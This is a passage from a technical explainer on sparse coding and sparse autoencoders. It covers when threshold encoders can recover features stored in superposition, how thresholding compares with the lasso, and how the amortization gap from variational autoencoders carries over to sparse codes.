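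Splitting v into two non-negative vectors and adding one variable for the maximum turns this into one linear program per feature, with 2N − 1 unknowns and M equations. Borobia and colleagues solved it for every feature of networks with up to 800 features in 400 dimensions. For one of the GPT-2 dictionaries of O'Neill and colleagues, the test would require solving 16,896 programs, each with 33,791 unknowns.

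In the three-direction example, the only way to write d₁ in terms of the other two directions is −d₂ − d₃, so both entries of v are −1 and κ₁ = 1 + 2 = 3. A threshold works for K = 2, as the step function in the earlier binary example showed. It fails for K = 3 because the code (1, 1, 1) and the empty code give the same activation.

In the uneven arrangement, feature 1 has its own axis, and features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along another. No combination of d₂ and d₃ equals d₁, so κ₁ is infinite. But d₂ = −d₃, so features 2 and 3 have κ = 2 and are guaranteed to be detectable only when one feature is active at a time.

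Borobia and colleagues show that when the test fails, at most M + 2 codes are enough to exhibit a collision, together with weights that make the weighted average of the active states equal that of the inactive ones. Anyone can check the collision by multiplying these codes by D and comparing the two weighted averages.

### A minimum strength

Beyond binary codes, the test again needs a minimum strength α > 0, because otherwise active states can be arbitrarily close to inactive ones. With strengths between α and 1, the program of Borobia and colleagues becomes

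κᵢ(α) = the minimum over v of max(α Σ vⱼ⁺, 1 + α Σ vⱼ⁻), subject to Σ vⱼdⱼ = dᵢ and |vⱼ| ≤ 1/α for all j

The condition is again K < κᵢ(α).

Only feature i's own minimum strength affects the result. The convex hull of the other features' permitted codes is the same whether those features always have strength 1 or can take any strength from α to 1. As Borobia and colleagues point out, changing how often each strength occurs also has no effect, because the guarantee has to hold for every code.

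In the three-direction example, both entries of v are still −1, so κᵢ(α) = 1 + 2α. With two active features, a threshold therefore works exactly when α > 1/2, meaning the weakest active strength is more than half the strongest possible one. The encoder E = Dᵀ then separates active from inactive pre-activations by a gap of α − 1/2.

At α = 1/2, no encoder can work. The codes (0.5, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 1) both contain feature 1, and their activations average to 0.5(d₁ + d₂ + d₃) = 0. The empty code, which doesn't contain feature 1, also has activation 0. Any plane with both codes' activations on one side has their average on that side too, so it can't separate them from the empty code.

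*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives a simpler sufficient condition. A threshold exists if the smallest active strength exceeds the sum of the largest error on an active feature and the largest error on an inactive one. The condition is for signed strengths, so it uses the absolute size of each estimate. In the three-direction example, these errors are 1/2 and 1, so the condition would require a strength above 1.5, which exceeds the maximum strength of 1. The hull test gives 1/2 because non-negative codes need only a one-sided threshold, and negative interference on an inactive feature cannot push its estimate above that threshold.

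Borobia and colleagues prove that the best threshold still classifies every state correctly if the noise vector is shorter than half the distance between the two hulls. In the three-direction example, this distance is α − 1/2, so the noise limit is 0.25 for binary features, as before, but falls to 0.05 if strengths can be as low as 0.6.

### The ceiling near M/2

Borobia and colleagues derive an upper limit on K that depends only on M. If N is larger than M + 1, no dictionary allows every binary code with more than ⌈M/2⌉ active features to be recovered using a separate threshold for each feature.

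The proof constructs a collision. Any M + 2 points in M dimensions are affinely dependent, which means that there are coefficients, not all zero, for which

Σ lⱼdⱼ = 0 and Σ lⱼ = 0

Let i be the feature whose coefficient lᵢ is largest in absolute value. Solving the first equation for dᵢ gives weights vⱼ = −lⱼ/lᵢ that lie between −1 and 1 and add up to 1. Their absolute values add up to at most M + 1. The positive weights therefore add up to at most M/2 + 1. The same bound holds for 1 plus the sum of the absolute values of the negative weights, so κᵢ ≤ M/2 + 1.

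The ceiling doesn't apply to the three-direction example, because N = M + 1, and thresholds work with two active features instead of one. Two such sets of directions in perpendicular planes, with N = 6 and M = 4, reach the ceiling of two active features.

The same arrangement works for any even M, with two perpendicular groups of M/2 + 1 equally spaced directions, but it has almost no margin at the ceiling. If M/2 features from one group are active, each at strength 1, each has a pre-activation of 2/M, while an inactive feature can reach 0. For M = 4,096, the gap is about 0.0005.

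### How the ceiling and the K² bound fit together

For binary features, one upper limit on K grows in proportion to M, and another grows only about as fast as √M. Both limits hold, so the lower one applies. Shi and colleagues observe that seemingly conflicting results often assume different decoders, feature distributions or permitted errors, but these two concern the same kind of threshold decoder, and neither assumes a margin.

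Suppose every row has unit gain, active strengths range from α to 1, and the lowest active pre-activation must exceed the highest inactive one by at least g. Let P be the largest total positive interference that K features can cause on an inactive feature, and let Q be the largest total negative interference that K − 1 features can cause on an active one. The lowest active pre-activation is α − Q and the highest inactive one is P, so P + Q can be at most α − g.

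This limit plays the same part as the tolerance ε in the explicit bound. The same argument gives

K − 1 ≤ (α − g) · √(M(N − 1)/(N − M))

whenever (K − 1)² is at most N − 1. If N is at least 2M, larger values of K are impossible, so the limit then applies to every K. In the three-direction example, the square root is 2, so two active features require α ≥ 1/2 + g. This agrees with the hull test.

For N much larger than M, the limit on K − 1 is about (α − g)√M, where α is the minimum feature strength and g is the required gap. Requiring a smaller gap allows more active features, but the limit still grows as √M even with no gap. With M = 4,096, N = 1,000,000, binary features and no required gap, at most 65 features can be active, compared with the ceiling of 2,048. A gap of 1/2 reduces the limit to 33, as does a minimum strength of 1/2 with no gap.

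The ceiling matters mainly when N is only slightly larger than M, as in the two perpendicular groups. Average interference is then low enough for many features to be active together, and affine dependence sets the limit.

Borobia and colleagues measured κ for random dictionaries with N = 2M. The measured value is for the worst feature in the dictionary, and every feature is detectable as long as K stays below it:

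| M | Ceiling on K | Limit on K from the interference floor | Measured κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 10 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 50 | 15 | 4.43 |
| 200 | 100 | 20 | 6.24 |
| 400 | 200 | 29 | 8.91 |

Borobia and colleagues fitted κ as growing with M to the power 0.50, as the K² bound would suggest. Four widths are too few to establish a scaling law, but κ rose by a factor of only 2.8 between the first row and the last, whereas growth in proportion to M would have multiplied it by eight. At M = 400, the random dictionaries handle less than a third of the active features that the interference floor would allow. Some of that difference comes from using random directions instead of the best ones, and some may arise because no dictionary of this shape can reach the limit.

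## Random combinations of features

The K² bound comes from the few combinations of features whose interference adds up worst. There are about 10²¹⁹ ways to choose 64 features out of 65,536, and for nearly all of them the positive and negative overlaps in a random dictionary largely cancel. If an encoder only has to find the right support for most combinations, M needs to grow only in proportion to K, up to a logarithmic factor.

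### Why typical interference grows as √K

Let E = Dᵀ, and suppose that K features are active at strength 1, with every set of K features equally likely. The interference on an inactive feature i is then the sum of K randomly chosen off-diagonal entries from row i of C. In a random dictionary, these entries average almost zero and have a mean square of about 1/M. Their sum therefore has a mean near zero and a standard deviation of

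σ = √(K/M)

Four times as many active features only double the typical interference, whereas the largest possible interference grows almost in proportion to K.

If no single entry dominates the sum, it is approximately Gaussian, and the probability that it exceeds a threshold t is at most exp(−t²M/(2K)). There are nearly N inactive features, so the expected number above the threshold is at most N exp(−t²M/(2K)). This falls to 1 at

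M = 2K ln N / t²

A threshold of 1/2 gives M = 8K ln N. It also leaves a margin of 1/2 for active features, whose pre-activations scatter around 1. Fewer active features than inactive ones are misclassified because there are far fewer active features.

For a million features with 100 active, 8K ln N is about 11,000 dimensions. Estimating every strength to within 1/2 for every code takes at least 37,700 dimensions. With 1,000 active features, the two figures are about 110,000 and 800,000.

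### 64 active features in 4,096 dimensions

For N = 65,536 and K = 64, the typical overlap at the interference floor is 0.0151, so σ is about 0.121. Assuming overlaps with random signs, the Gaussian approximation gives these average numbers of errors per input:

| Threshold | Inactive features reported | Active features missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 31 | 0.00002 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
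| 0.7 | 0.0002 | 0.4 |

At a threshold of 0.6, the two kinds of error together average about 0.05 per input, so the encoder finds exactly the right support for about 95% of inputs. The threshold with the fewest errors is the point where a pre-activation is equally likely to come from an active or an inactive feature:

t = ½ + σ² ln((N − K)/K)

It lies above the midpoint because inactive features outnumber active ones by 1,023 to one. Here it is 0.60.

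The error rates are sensitive to σ. In a random dictionary, σ is 0.125 instead of 0.121, and a threshold of 0.6 then gives about 0.05 false features and 0.04 missed ones. This 3% increase in interference more than doubles the number of false features.

With more active features, performance declines gradually. The next table uses the best threshold for each K.

| K | Best threshold | Inactive features reported | Active features missed |
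|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 128 | 0.68 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 256 | 0.83 | 21 | 60 |

With K = 128, the encoder almost never recovers the exact support, but it finds about 97% of the active features and marks only two inactive ones as active.

The Gaussian approximation can fail badly if a few overlaps are large. Suppose every feature has one close neighbour with an inner product of 0.6. Each of the 64 active features then raises its neighbour's pre-activation to around 0.6. About half of the neighbours exceed the threshold, giving about 32 false features per input instead of 0.02. The mean squared overlap barely changes, because the neighbour adds only 0.36 to a row's total squared overlap of 15. Theorems for fixed dictionaries therefore limit the coherence as well as the average.

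### Weak features and strong ones

The figures so far are for features of equal strength. If one of the 64 features has strength 0.2 and the rest have strength 1, an encoder with a threshold of 0.6 detects the weak feature only when interference adds at least 0.4, which happens about once in 2,300 times. With a threshold of 0.2, the encoder would detect it half the time but would also report about 3,200 inactive features as active.

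For general strengths, the typical interference is ‖s‖/√M, so the encoder may miss features that are weak compared with the rest of the code. If the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, typical interference falls to 0.07, and a threshold of 0.29 gives about one false feature per input. But the encoder then misses about 18 of the 64 active features, mostly those with strengths below 0.29. This would add little to the reconstruction error, because the missed features account for only about 2% of the total squared strength.

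One very strong feature can cause more errors than many ordinary ones. If one active feature has strength 30 and the other 63 have strength 1, the strong feature alone shifts a typical pre-activation by 0.45. At a threshold of 0.6, the encoder marks more than 6,000 inactive features as active. Per-input inference can subtract the strong feature's contribution before identifying the others.

Statisticians have studied this trade-off under the name marginal regression. They treat the columns of D as variables that might explain y and keep those whose inner products with y are large. This is a tied encoder with a threshold on the absolute pre-activation. They compare it with the lasso, their name for minimizing the sparse-coding objective Q.

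Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal (2008), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery*, analyse a version that keeps the K largest absolute inner products, much as TopK does. Their dictionary has independent Gaussian entries, and the activation includes Gaussian noise. They measure how weak the weakest feature is by the minimum-to-average ratio

MAR = (smallest active strength)² / (mean squared active strength)

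This is 1 when all active strengths have equal size. With SNR for the ratio of signal energy to noise energy, they prove that the method finds the support with probability approaching 1 as N and K grow, with K at most N/2, if M exceeds

8 · (1 + SNR)/(MAR · SNR) · K ln(N − K)

by any fixed percentage. In simulations with N = 100 and 1,000 trials per setting, this formula matched the point at which the success rate fell below about 99.5%.

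Without noise, the requirement becomes (8/MAR) K ln(N − K), which for equal strengths is almost the same as the 8K ln N above. It falls no further because interference grows in proportion to the signal. In the noiseless limit, the lasso needs about 2K ln(N − K) + K + 1 dimensions, provided MAR stays above a fixed positive value as the problem grows. Fletcher and colleagues conclude that the lasso's main advantage at low noise is that it can detect small coefficients.

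For N = 65,536 and K = 64, these formulas give the following numbers of dimensions:

| Strengths | K largest inner products | Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 5,700 | 1,500 |
| One at 0.2, the rest at 1 | 140,000 | 1,500 |

The first figure exceeds 4,096, even though a threshold of 0.6 makes few errors at 4,096. The constant 8 includes the same margin for active features as for inactive ones, but active features don't need that much when K is much smaller than N. The second figure exceeds N, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a dictionary in superposition if even one feature is that weak.

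Noise makes weak features hard for any method to recover. Fletcher and colleagues prove that even an exhaustive search over supports fails if M is below about 2K ln(N − K)/(MAR · SNR) + K.

### When strengths can vary without limit

Results for random dictionaries don't show what happens for one particular D. Genovese, Jin and colleagues (2012), in *A Comparison of the Lasso and Marginal Regression*, start from the condition for a single code. Some threshold finds the code's exact support if every active feature has a larger absolute pre-activation than every inactive feature.

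No dictionary with overlapping active directions satisfies this condition for all strengths above a minimum. Genovese and colleagues prove that suitable strengths can always cancel the pre-activation of some active feature. In the three-direction example, the code (0.5, 1, 0) cancels feature 1's pre-activation. With an overlap of −0.015, the second feature would have to be about 66 times as strong as the first to do the same.

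A limit on the range of strengths makes such guarantees possible again. Kazemitabar, Amini and Talwalkar (2019), in *On the support recovery of marginal regression*, assume that the strongest active feature is at most R times as strong as the weakest, and that the method knows K. Consider a support whose directions are all perpendicular, and an inactive feature that overlaps with them. The worst code gives strength 1 to the active feature with the smallest overlap and strength R to all the others, with signs that make the contributions add. The inactive feature stays below the weakest active one if

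R × (the sum of the other absolute overlaps) + (the smallest absolute overlap) < 1

When the features have equal strengths (R = 1), the condition is that the absolute overlaps sum to less than 1. The lasso has the same condition in this setting, so it has no advantage. With 64 overlaps of 0.0151, the sum is 0.97 and both methods work, but thresholding loses its guarantee once R exceeds 1.03. Kazemitabar and colleagues show that if R is unlimited, only a dictionary of perpendicular directions works, which rules out superposition.

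They also find that sparse overlaps help recovery. If each active feature overlaps with only a small group of other active features, and each inactive feature overlaps with only a few active ones, the permitted overlap depends on the group size instead of K.

### Where thresholding can beat the lasso

For an individual code, the lasso isn't always better. One of the examples from Genovese and colleagues has two active features with strengths 2 and 1 and an inner product of −0.75. Their pre-activations are 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Whether an inactive feature causes an error depends on its overlaps with them:

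| Overlaps of the inactive feature | Its pre-activation | Thresholding | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 and −0.85 | 0.85 | Fails | Finds the support |
| −0.4 and 0.8 | 0 | Finds the support | Reports the inactive feature |

In the first row, 0.85 is larger than the second active feature's 0.5, so no threshold separates them. In the second row, the inactive feature receives no net interference, but the lasso still gives it a nonzero strength because using it slightly lowers the L1 penalty. This false strength is proportional to λ, so it vanishes as λ goes to zero.

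Genovese and colleagues also compare the methods on random Gaussian dictionaries with noise of unit variance. All active strengths equal √(2r ln N), the number of active features is about N^(1−ϑ), and M is much larger than K. In this setting, thresholding and the lasso have the same three regimes:

- If r exceeds (1 + √(1 − ϑ))², both find the exact support with probability approaching 1.
- If r lies between ϑ and that value, both find most active features but not all.
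- If r is below ϑ, no method does usefully better than reporting nothing.

This tie does not contradict the gap that Fletcher and colleagues found. Because M is so much larger than K, interference is negligible compared with the noise, so the lasso gains little by removing the interference. In the ideal case y = Ds, interference is the only source of error. Replacing noise with interference in the first formula puts the boundary for N = 65,536 and K = 64 near M = 3,700, which fits the low error rates at M = 4,096.

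### Random supports in a fixed dictionary

Genovese and colleagues study how often thresholding works by keeping D fixed and making the code random. Each feature is active independently with the same probability, and active strengths come from a distribution that excludes values near zero. They bound the probability that interference exceeds half the minimum strength, first for each feature and then for all N together. If interference never exceeds that level, inactive features stay below it and active ones stay above it.

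When the ratio of strongest to weakest feature is bounded, three conditions are enough for success with probability approaching 1:

- The coherence is at most a small constant divided by ln N.
- The average overlap in each row of C is at most a small constant divided by K.
- K ln N times the mean squared overlap in each row goes to zero.

In a random dictionary the mean squared overlap is about 1/M, so the third condition requires M to be much larger than K ln N. By contrast, a guarantee that covers every support and relies only on coherence requires every overlap to be at most of order 1/K.

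Bajwa, Calderbank and Jafarpour (2010), in *Why Gabor Frames?*, assume that only the support is random and allow arbitrary strengths, including all positive ones. The most general lasso theorem they cite requires strengths with independent random signs. They require the coherence μ to be at most 0.1/√(2 ln N) and the average coherence ν to be at most μ/√M, where ν is the largest absolute average overlap in any row of C.

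The limit on ν matters because positive strengths don't cancel each other out. If a feature's overlaps with the others average 0.01, 64 active features of strength 1 add 0.64 to its pre-activation on average. A fixed bias can remove this shift if K is constant, but not if K varies between 32 and 96, because the shift then varies between 0.32 and 0.96.

Under these conditions, with N at least 128 and K at most M/(2 ln N), Bajwa and colleagues prove that thresholding returns the wrong support with probability at most 6/N. As the noise vanishes, their requirement on the weakest feature becomes

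MAR > 800 K μ² ln N

For the best dictionaries, μ² is close to 1/M, so M must exceed about (800/MAR) K ln N. This bound grows at the same rate as the one from Fletcher and colleagues, but its constant is a hundred times larger. With M = 4,096 and N = 65,536, it requires MAR to be greater than 2 even for K = 1. MAR cannot exceed 1, so the theorem covers no code at this size. Bajwa and colleagues call their constant somewhat conservative based on extensive simulations, and the Gaussian estimate supports that view.

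The threshold also differs from the bias of a sparse autoencoder, which is the same for every input. Without noise, the threshold is proportional to μ‖s‖√(ln N), so it is higher for inputs with a larger total strength. A fixed threshold suited to weak inputs would let through too many false features on strong ones. Choosing the K largest pre-activations avoids this problem, but only if K is known.

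When some features are too weak, the same threshold still reports no false features and misses only features below a certain strength relative to the average, with probability above 1 − 6/N. Bajwa and colleagues point out that no such result is possible for the method that always keeps K features, because it reports a false feature for each active one it misses.

For well-spread dictionaries, both thresholding and the lasso allow K of order M/ln N. The lasso requires MAR to be at least of order K ln N/(M · SNR), which goes to zero as noise disappears. Thresholding has the same requirement, and it also needs MAR to be at least of order K ln N/M, however little noise there is. However, thresholding doesn't need the active directions to be far from linearly dependent, since it identifies the support without solving for the strengths.

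### Encoders that learn their dictionary

A sparse autoencoder has to learn the dictionary D, but thresholding can work with an approximation of it. Suppose that each encoder row has unit length and lies within distance δ of the true direction dᵢ. If the true directions are spread evenly, so that DDᵀ is a multiple of the identity, the error in the row adds at most δ√(K/M) to the typical interference. The total is therefore at most (1 + δ)√(K/M), and the gain is at least 1 − δ²/2.

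With δ = 0.2 in the 4,096-dimensional case, a threshold of 0.6 gives at most about 1.2 false features and 0.3 missed ones per input. The estimated supports are still mostly right, so a learning algorithm can use them to improve the dictionary and then estimate the supports again.

Dictionary learning algorithms with provable guarantees predate sparse autoencoders for language models. In *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015) give an efficient algorithm that works almost up to the information-theoretic limit for sparse recovery with low-coherence dictionaries. Earlier algorithms that approached this limit took time exponential in some parameter of the problem. Arora and colleagues also observe that several provable algorithms look simple enough for a neural circuit to implement.

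O'Neill and colleagues describe recovery results for ReLU autoencoders, such as those of Rangamani and colleagues (2018) and Nguyen and colleagues (2019), as local and distribution-specific. A local guarantee applies when training starts close enough to the right dictionary, and a distribution-specific one assumes that the codes are generated in a particular way. Neither ensures correct output for every sparse code.

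Training can also fail to exploit sparsity at all when the architecture has no threshold after its linear readout. Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders*, study codes whose entries are zero with some fixed probability and Gaussian otherwise. Their network compresses the N entries to the M signs of Ds and then applies a linear readout. In the limit of large N and M, gradient descent converges to a solution with mean squared error

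1 − (2/π)(M/N)

for entries of unit variance. This is the same error as for Gaussian codes without any zeros. With one dimension for every 16 features, it is 0.96, barely below the error of 1 from always returning zero.

Kögler and colleagues prove that applying a suitable nonlinear function to each output lowers the error, and that adding more layers lowers it further. The nonlinear function plays the same role as an encoder's threshold. But the theorem concerns activations reduced to signs and codes in which the number of active entries grows in proportion to N, so its error figures don't apply to ordinary sparse autoencoders.

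When D and E train together, the dictionary can adapt to the threshold. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, TopK encoders trained this way on known codes recovered them well enough to restore nearly perfect alignment between two networks whenever M exceeded K ln(N/K). Alignment was measured by how accurately a linear regression predicted one network's activations from the other's recovered codes, and this measure tolerates some errors in the support.

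K ln(N/K) dimensions are not sufficient for larger dictionaries. For N = 65,536 and K = 64, this gives M = 444. Even with overlaps at their lower bound for that M, typical interference would be 0.38, and the 64 largest pre-activations would include only about 18 of the 64 active features. This estimate assumes random signs, and a learned dictionary might do somewhat better.

### Most codes and all codes

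These results are compatible with the impossibility of recovering every code exactly, even for the same input, because an encoder can find the right support without getting the strengths exactly right. In the 4,096-dimensional case, a JumpReLU encoder with a threshold of 0.6 finds the right support about 95% of the time, but interference still shifts each active strength by about 0.12, so hardly any output is exactly right. When the support is right, Bajwa and colleagues can recover the exact strengths with a least-squares refit, a step that a single-layer encoder lacks.

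### Features that occur together

A random support makes every set of K features equally likely. In text, however, the same combinations recur. A legal contract, for example, activates many features related to law. A guarantee that holds for most random supports is therefore of little use for text, because the combinations that occur may be among the exceptions.

Suppose features 1 and 2 have an inner product of −0.5. If 64 of 65,536 features are active at random, feature 2 is active about once in every 1,000 times that feature 1 is. When both have strength 1, feature 1 has a pre-activation of about 0.5, so an encoder with a threshold of 0.6 usually misses it. This error is rare when features combine at random, but if feature 1 only ever occurs together with feature 2, the encoder misses feature 1 most of the time it is active, even though the overlap is the same.

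Correlation also affects features outside the pair. For directions that are spread evenly, the sum of the squared pre-activations is yᵀDDᵀy = (N/M)‖y‖². Dividing by N gives

mean squared pre-activation = ‖y‖²/M

This holds for every code, regardless of why its features are active together. If the 64 active directions are perpendicular and all strengths are 1, ‖y‖² is 64 and the typical pre-activation is 0.125. If each pair of active directions has an inner product of 0.1, ‖y‖² rises to 467 and the typical pre-activation to 0.34. Features that often occur together therefore cause much more interference when their directions are similar. They do not interfere with each other when their directions are perpendicular, and Elhage and colleagues saw this arrangement emerge for correlated features in small networks.

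Correlated features also make the number of active features vary. Suppose half of all inputs activate 32 features and half activate 96, with the active features otherwise chosen at random. The average is still 64, but at a threshold of 0.6 the average number of false features per input rises from 0.02 to about 0.85, almost all of them on inputs with 96 active features. TopK with k = 64 would do worse, because it would keep at least 32 inactive features on every input with 32 active ones and miss at least 32 active features on every input with 96.

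## The amortization gap in variational autoencoders

Counting missed and false features requires knowing the true code. Researchers can also measure what a shared encoder loses by comparing its output with the best output that a separate search finds for the same input. They had already made this comparison for variational autoencoders when O'Neill and colleagues borrowed the term "amortization gap" for sparse autoencoders.

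A variational autoencoder learns to generate data such as images. Its generative model draws a latent code s from a simple distribution p(s), usually a standard Gaussian, and a decoder network turns s into a distribution over inputs y. Ideally, training would maximize log p(y), the log-probability that the model gives to each training input, but computing it requires an intractable integral over all codes. Training therefore maximizes the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

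L[q] = the average of log p(y, s) − log q(s), with s drawn from q

The distribution q approximates the posterior p(s | y), the distribution of codes that could have produced y. The ELBO is lower than log p(y) by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the posterior, which is zero only if the two distributions match. A shared inference network, the encoder, maps y to the parameters of q, typically a mean and a variance for each entry of s.

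### Two sources of error

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split this shortfall in two. Let q\* be the distribution with the highest ELBO for one particular input, within the family of distributions that the encoder can output. Then

log p(y) − L[q] = (log p(y) − L[q\*]) + (L[q\*] − L[q])

The left-hand side is the inference gap. The first bracket is the approximation gap, which arises because the family may not contain the posterior. For example, a Gaussian cannot match a posterior with two peaks. The second bracket is the amortization gap, the loss from computing q with a shared network instead of optimizing it for each input.

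To estimate these terms, Cremer and colleagues needed three quantities for each image:

- L[q], which they computed from the encoder's output with 5,000 samples.
- L[q\*], which they found by discarding the encoder's output and optimizing q for that image alone, starting from p(s), until the ELBO stopped improving.
- log p(y), for which they took the higher of two lower bounds. One weights samples from q by how well they explain the image. The other moves samples from p(s) to the posterior through 10,000 intermediate distributions.

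They checked the second bound on simulated data by computing an upper bound as well. The two differed by at most 0.1 nats (units of natural log-probability) for the simpler datasets and 1 nat for the hardest. The search for q\* has no such check. If it stops too early, the amortization gap looks smaller and the approximation gap looks larger by the same amount.

The table gives their main results in nats per training image. The flexible family transforms a Gaussian through additional small networks.

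| Images | Family of q | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Gaussian | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| MNIST | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Gaussian | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, simplified) | Gaussian | 14.75 | 37.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 |

The amortization gap was about half of the total inference gap on MNIST and most of it on the photographs. These 2018 experiments used small networks and 1,000 images per dataset, except for CIFAR-10, where they used 100. They still show that the encoder can be a larger source of error than the family of distributions.

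When Cremer and colleagues widened the encoder's hidden layers from 200 to 500 units, the amortization gap of the Gaussian models fell from 1.34 to 1.11 on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST. They also trained new decoders, so the larger encoder may not account for all of the change.

Another experiment held the decoder fixed and trained new encoders with no hidden layers. Of the encoders studied, these are the most similar to a sparse autoencoder's. With a Gaussian q, the amortization gap on MNIST was 43.22 nats and the approximation gap was 1.91 nats. Using flexible families for q reduced the amortization gap to about 13 nats. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra networks compensating for a weak encoder, and little came from a better match to the posterior's shape.

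### The generative model adapts

A decoder trained with an approximate posterior q can learn to produce true posteriors that q fits well. Cremer and colleagues tested this by taking decoders trained with different families of q and fitting the best Gaussian to each image's posterior. On MNIST, the approximation gap was 1.43 nats for the decoder trained with Gaussians and 24.60 nats for the one trained with the flexible family. On Fashion-MNIST, the gaps were 3.06 and 35.05 nats.

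Larger decoders adapted better, with the Gaussian approximation gap on MNIST falling from 3.90 nats with no hidden layers to 1.63 with four. The training schedule also mattered. Cremer and colleagues normally phased in the entropy term, −log q(s), early in training. Without this step, the decoder trained with the flexible family had a Gaussian gap of only 2.73 nats on MNIST.

These experiments show adaptation to the family of q, not to the size of the inference network. Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018) argue more broadly in *Iterative Amortized Inference* that generative models can accommodate suboptimal posterior estimates. A small gap in a trained model may therefore mean that the decoder has become easier to invert but models the data less well.

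A dictionary can change in a similar way. Suppose that the three directions in the plane only occur in pairs of equal strength. The code (1, 1, 0) produces the activation d₁ + d₂ = −d₃, a unit vector, so a learned dictionary of −d₁, −d₂ and −d₃ can represent every pair with one active entry. A one-pass ReLU encoder recovers these new codes exactly, even though each learned feature stands for a pair of true ones. Per-input inference would also favor this dictionary because it halves the L1 penalty, so the encoder is not the only cause.

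### Refining the first estimate

Marino and colleagues tried to close the gap with an encoder that runs several times on the same input. At each step, it receives the current estimate of q and the gradient of the ELBO, and outputs a better estimate. If the decoder's output has Gaussian noise of variance σ², the gradient for the mean μ of q is, apart from averaging over samples,

Jᵀ(y − ŷ)/σ² − (μ − μₚ)/σₚ²

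where ŷ is the reconstruction, J describes how it changes with the code, and μₚ and σₚ² are the mean and variance of p(s). For a linear decoder, J is the dictionary D, and the first term becomes Dᵀ(y − Ds)/σ². Apart from the factor 1/σ², this is what ISTA computes on every pass: the inner product of the residual with each feature direction. The second term pulls the estimate towards the prior, as ISTA's subtraction of ηλ/2 does for sparse codes. ISTA applies these corrections by a fixed rule, whereas the iterative encoder learns how to apply them.

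Marino and colleagues also show that, under mild assumptions, a standard encoder is an iterative encoder that stops after one step. Similarly, a single-layer threshold encoder with suitable weights performs one step of ISTA.

On held-out MNIST images, the iterative encoder was faster than conventional optimizers and reached better estimates. It remained stable for hundreds of steps, though it was trained with only 16. The generative models also improved, with negative log-likelihood falling from 84.14 to 83.84 nats on MNIST and perplexity falling from 323 to 285 on a collection of news articles (lower is better for both). Each kind of encoder trained with its own generative model, so these figures do not measure the amortization gap directly. The iterative encoder also needs more computation per input.

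### When one function is enough

Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, ask when a shared function can match separate optimization exactly. The shared function can never do better, because separate optimization can choose any distribution that the function could output. It can do equally well only if there is an ideal inference function, which maps every input in the dataset to its own optimum, and the encoder's architecture can express that function.

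Such a function is guaranteed to exist for what Margossian and Blei call simple hierarchical models. In these models, each input yₙ depends only on its own code sₙ and on parameters θ that all inputs share:

p(θ) × the product over n of p(sₙ | θ) p(yₙ | sₙ, θ)

They prove that, among a broad class of models with one code per input, no other dependence structure guarantees an ideal function for every choice of distributions.

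When a function of the observation can close the amortization gap, a small network may be enough to learn it. In a linear Gaussian model with 10,000 observations, the optimal mean is a straight-line function of yₙ and the variance is constant, so three learned parameters close the gap. In a nonlinear model with the same number of observations, two hidden layers of four units could close it, although training sometimes failed to converge. For 10,000 clothing images, the network needed 64 units per layer.

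A larger network does not help if its input lacks information needed to infer the code. In one time series, each code depends on both the current and previous observations. A network given only the current observation failed to match separate optimization of each code even with 20 units per layer, while a network given both observations succeeded with four. In hidden Markov models, where each code depends on the previous code, an ideal function generally needs the whole dataset as input.

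Sparse coding has the simple hierarchical structure if the model treats activations separately. The dictionary D corresponds to θ, and the best code for an activation depends only on that activation and D. Mencattini and colleagues argue that this independence assumption is wrong for vision models, where one object covers many neighbouring image patches. They propose a model that links the codes of neighbouring patches, so the best code for a patch depends on more than its own activation. Under that model, neither an encoder nor per-input inference can be ideal in general if it uses only one activation at a time.

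### The gap for sparse codes

The counterpart for sparse codes is the gap in the sparse-coding objective Q (squared reconstruction error plus λ‖s‖₁), averaged over activations:

Gap(f) = E[Q(f(y)) − min Q(s)], with the minimum over the permitted codes for each activation

Both terms use the same dictionary.

Mencattini and colleagues describe training a sparse autoencoder as amortized maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference, which means learning to output the most probable code. If the activation has Gaussian noise of variance σ² and each strength has a Laplace prior proportional to exp(−a|sᵢ|), then −2σ² log p(y, s) equals Q(s) up to a constant, with λ = 2σ²a. Dividing a difference in Q by 2σ² therefore gives a difference in log-probability, in nats.

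The terms correspond as follows:

| Variational autoencoder | Sparse coding |
|---|---|
| Decoder network | Linear dictionary D |
| Prior p(s) | Penalty λ‖s‖₁ |
| Encoder's distribution q | Encoder's single code f(y) |
| Best distribution q\* for one input | Minimizer of Q for one activation |
| ELBO | −Q/(2σ²), up to a constant |
| Amortization gap | Excess of Q over its minimum, divided by 2σ² |
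| Approximation gap | No finite counterpart |

The last row follows from replacing the single code with a narrow Gaussian of fixed width centred on it. Because the width is fixed, the entropy terms in L[q\*] and L[q] are equal and cancel from the amortization gap. As the width shrinks to zero, that gap approaches the amount by which Q exceeds its minimum, divided by 2σ². The approximation gap grows without limit, because the KL divergence from a single point to a continuous posterior is infinite. A sparse autoencoder's output therefore cannot indicate that two different codes explain an activation almost equally well, and the amortization gap doesn't measure this limitation.

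Sparse coding has an advantage here because Q is convex in s for a fixed dictionary, so a search cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. Margossian and Blei suggest an informal test for variational models, which is to run a few steps of separate optimization from the encoder's output and see whether the result improves. They warn that improvement may take many steps if the optimization landscape is difficult. For sparse codes, one ISTA pass with step size 1/L lowers Q unless the code is already optimal.

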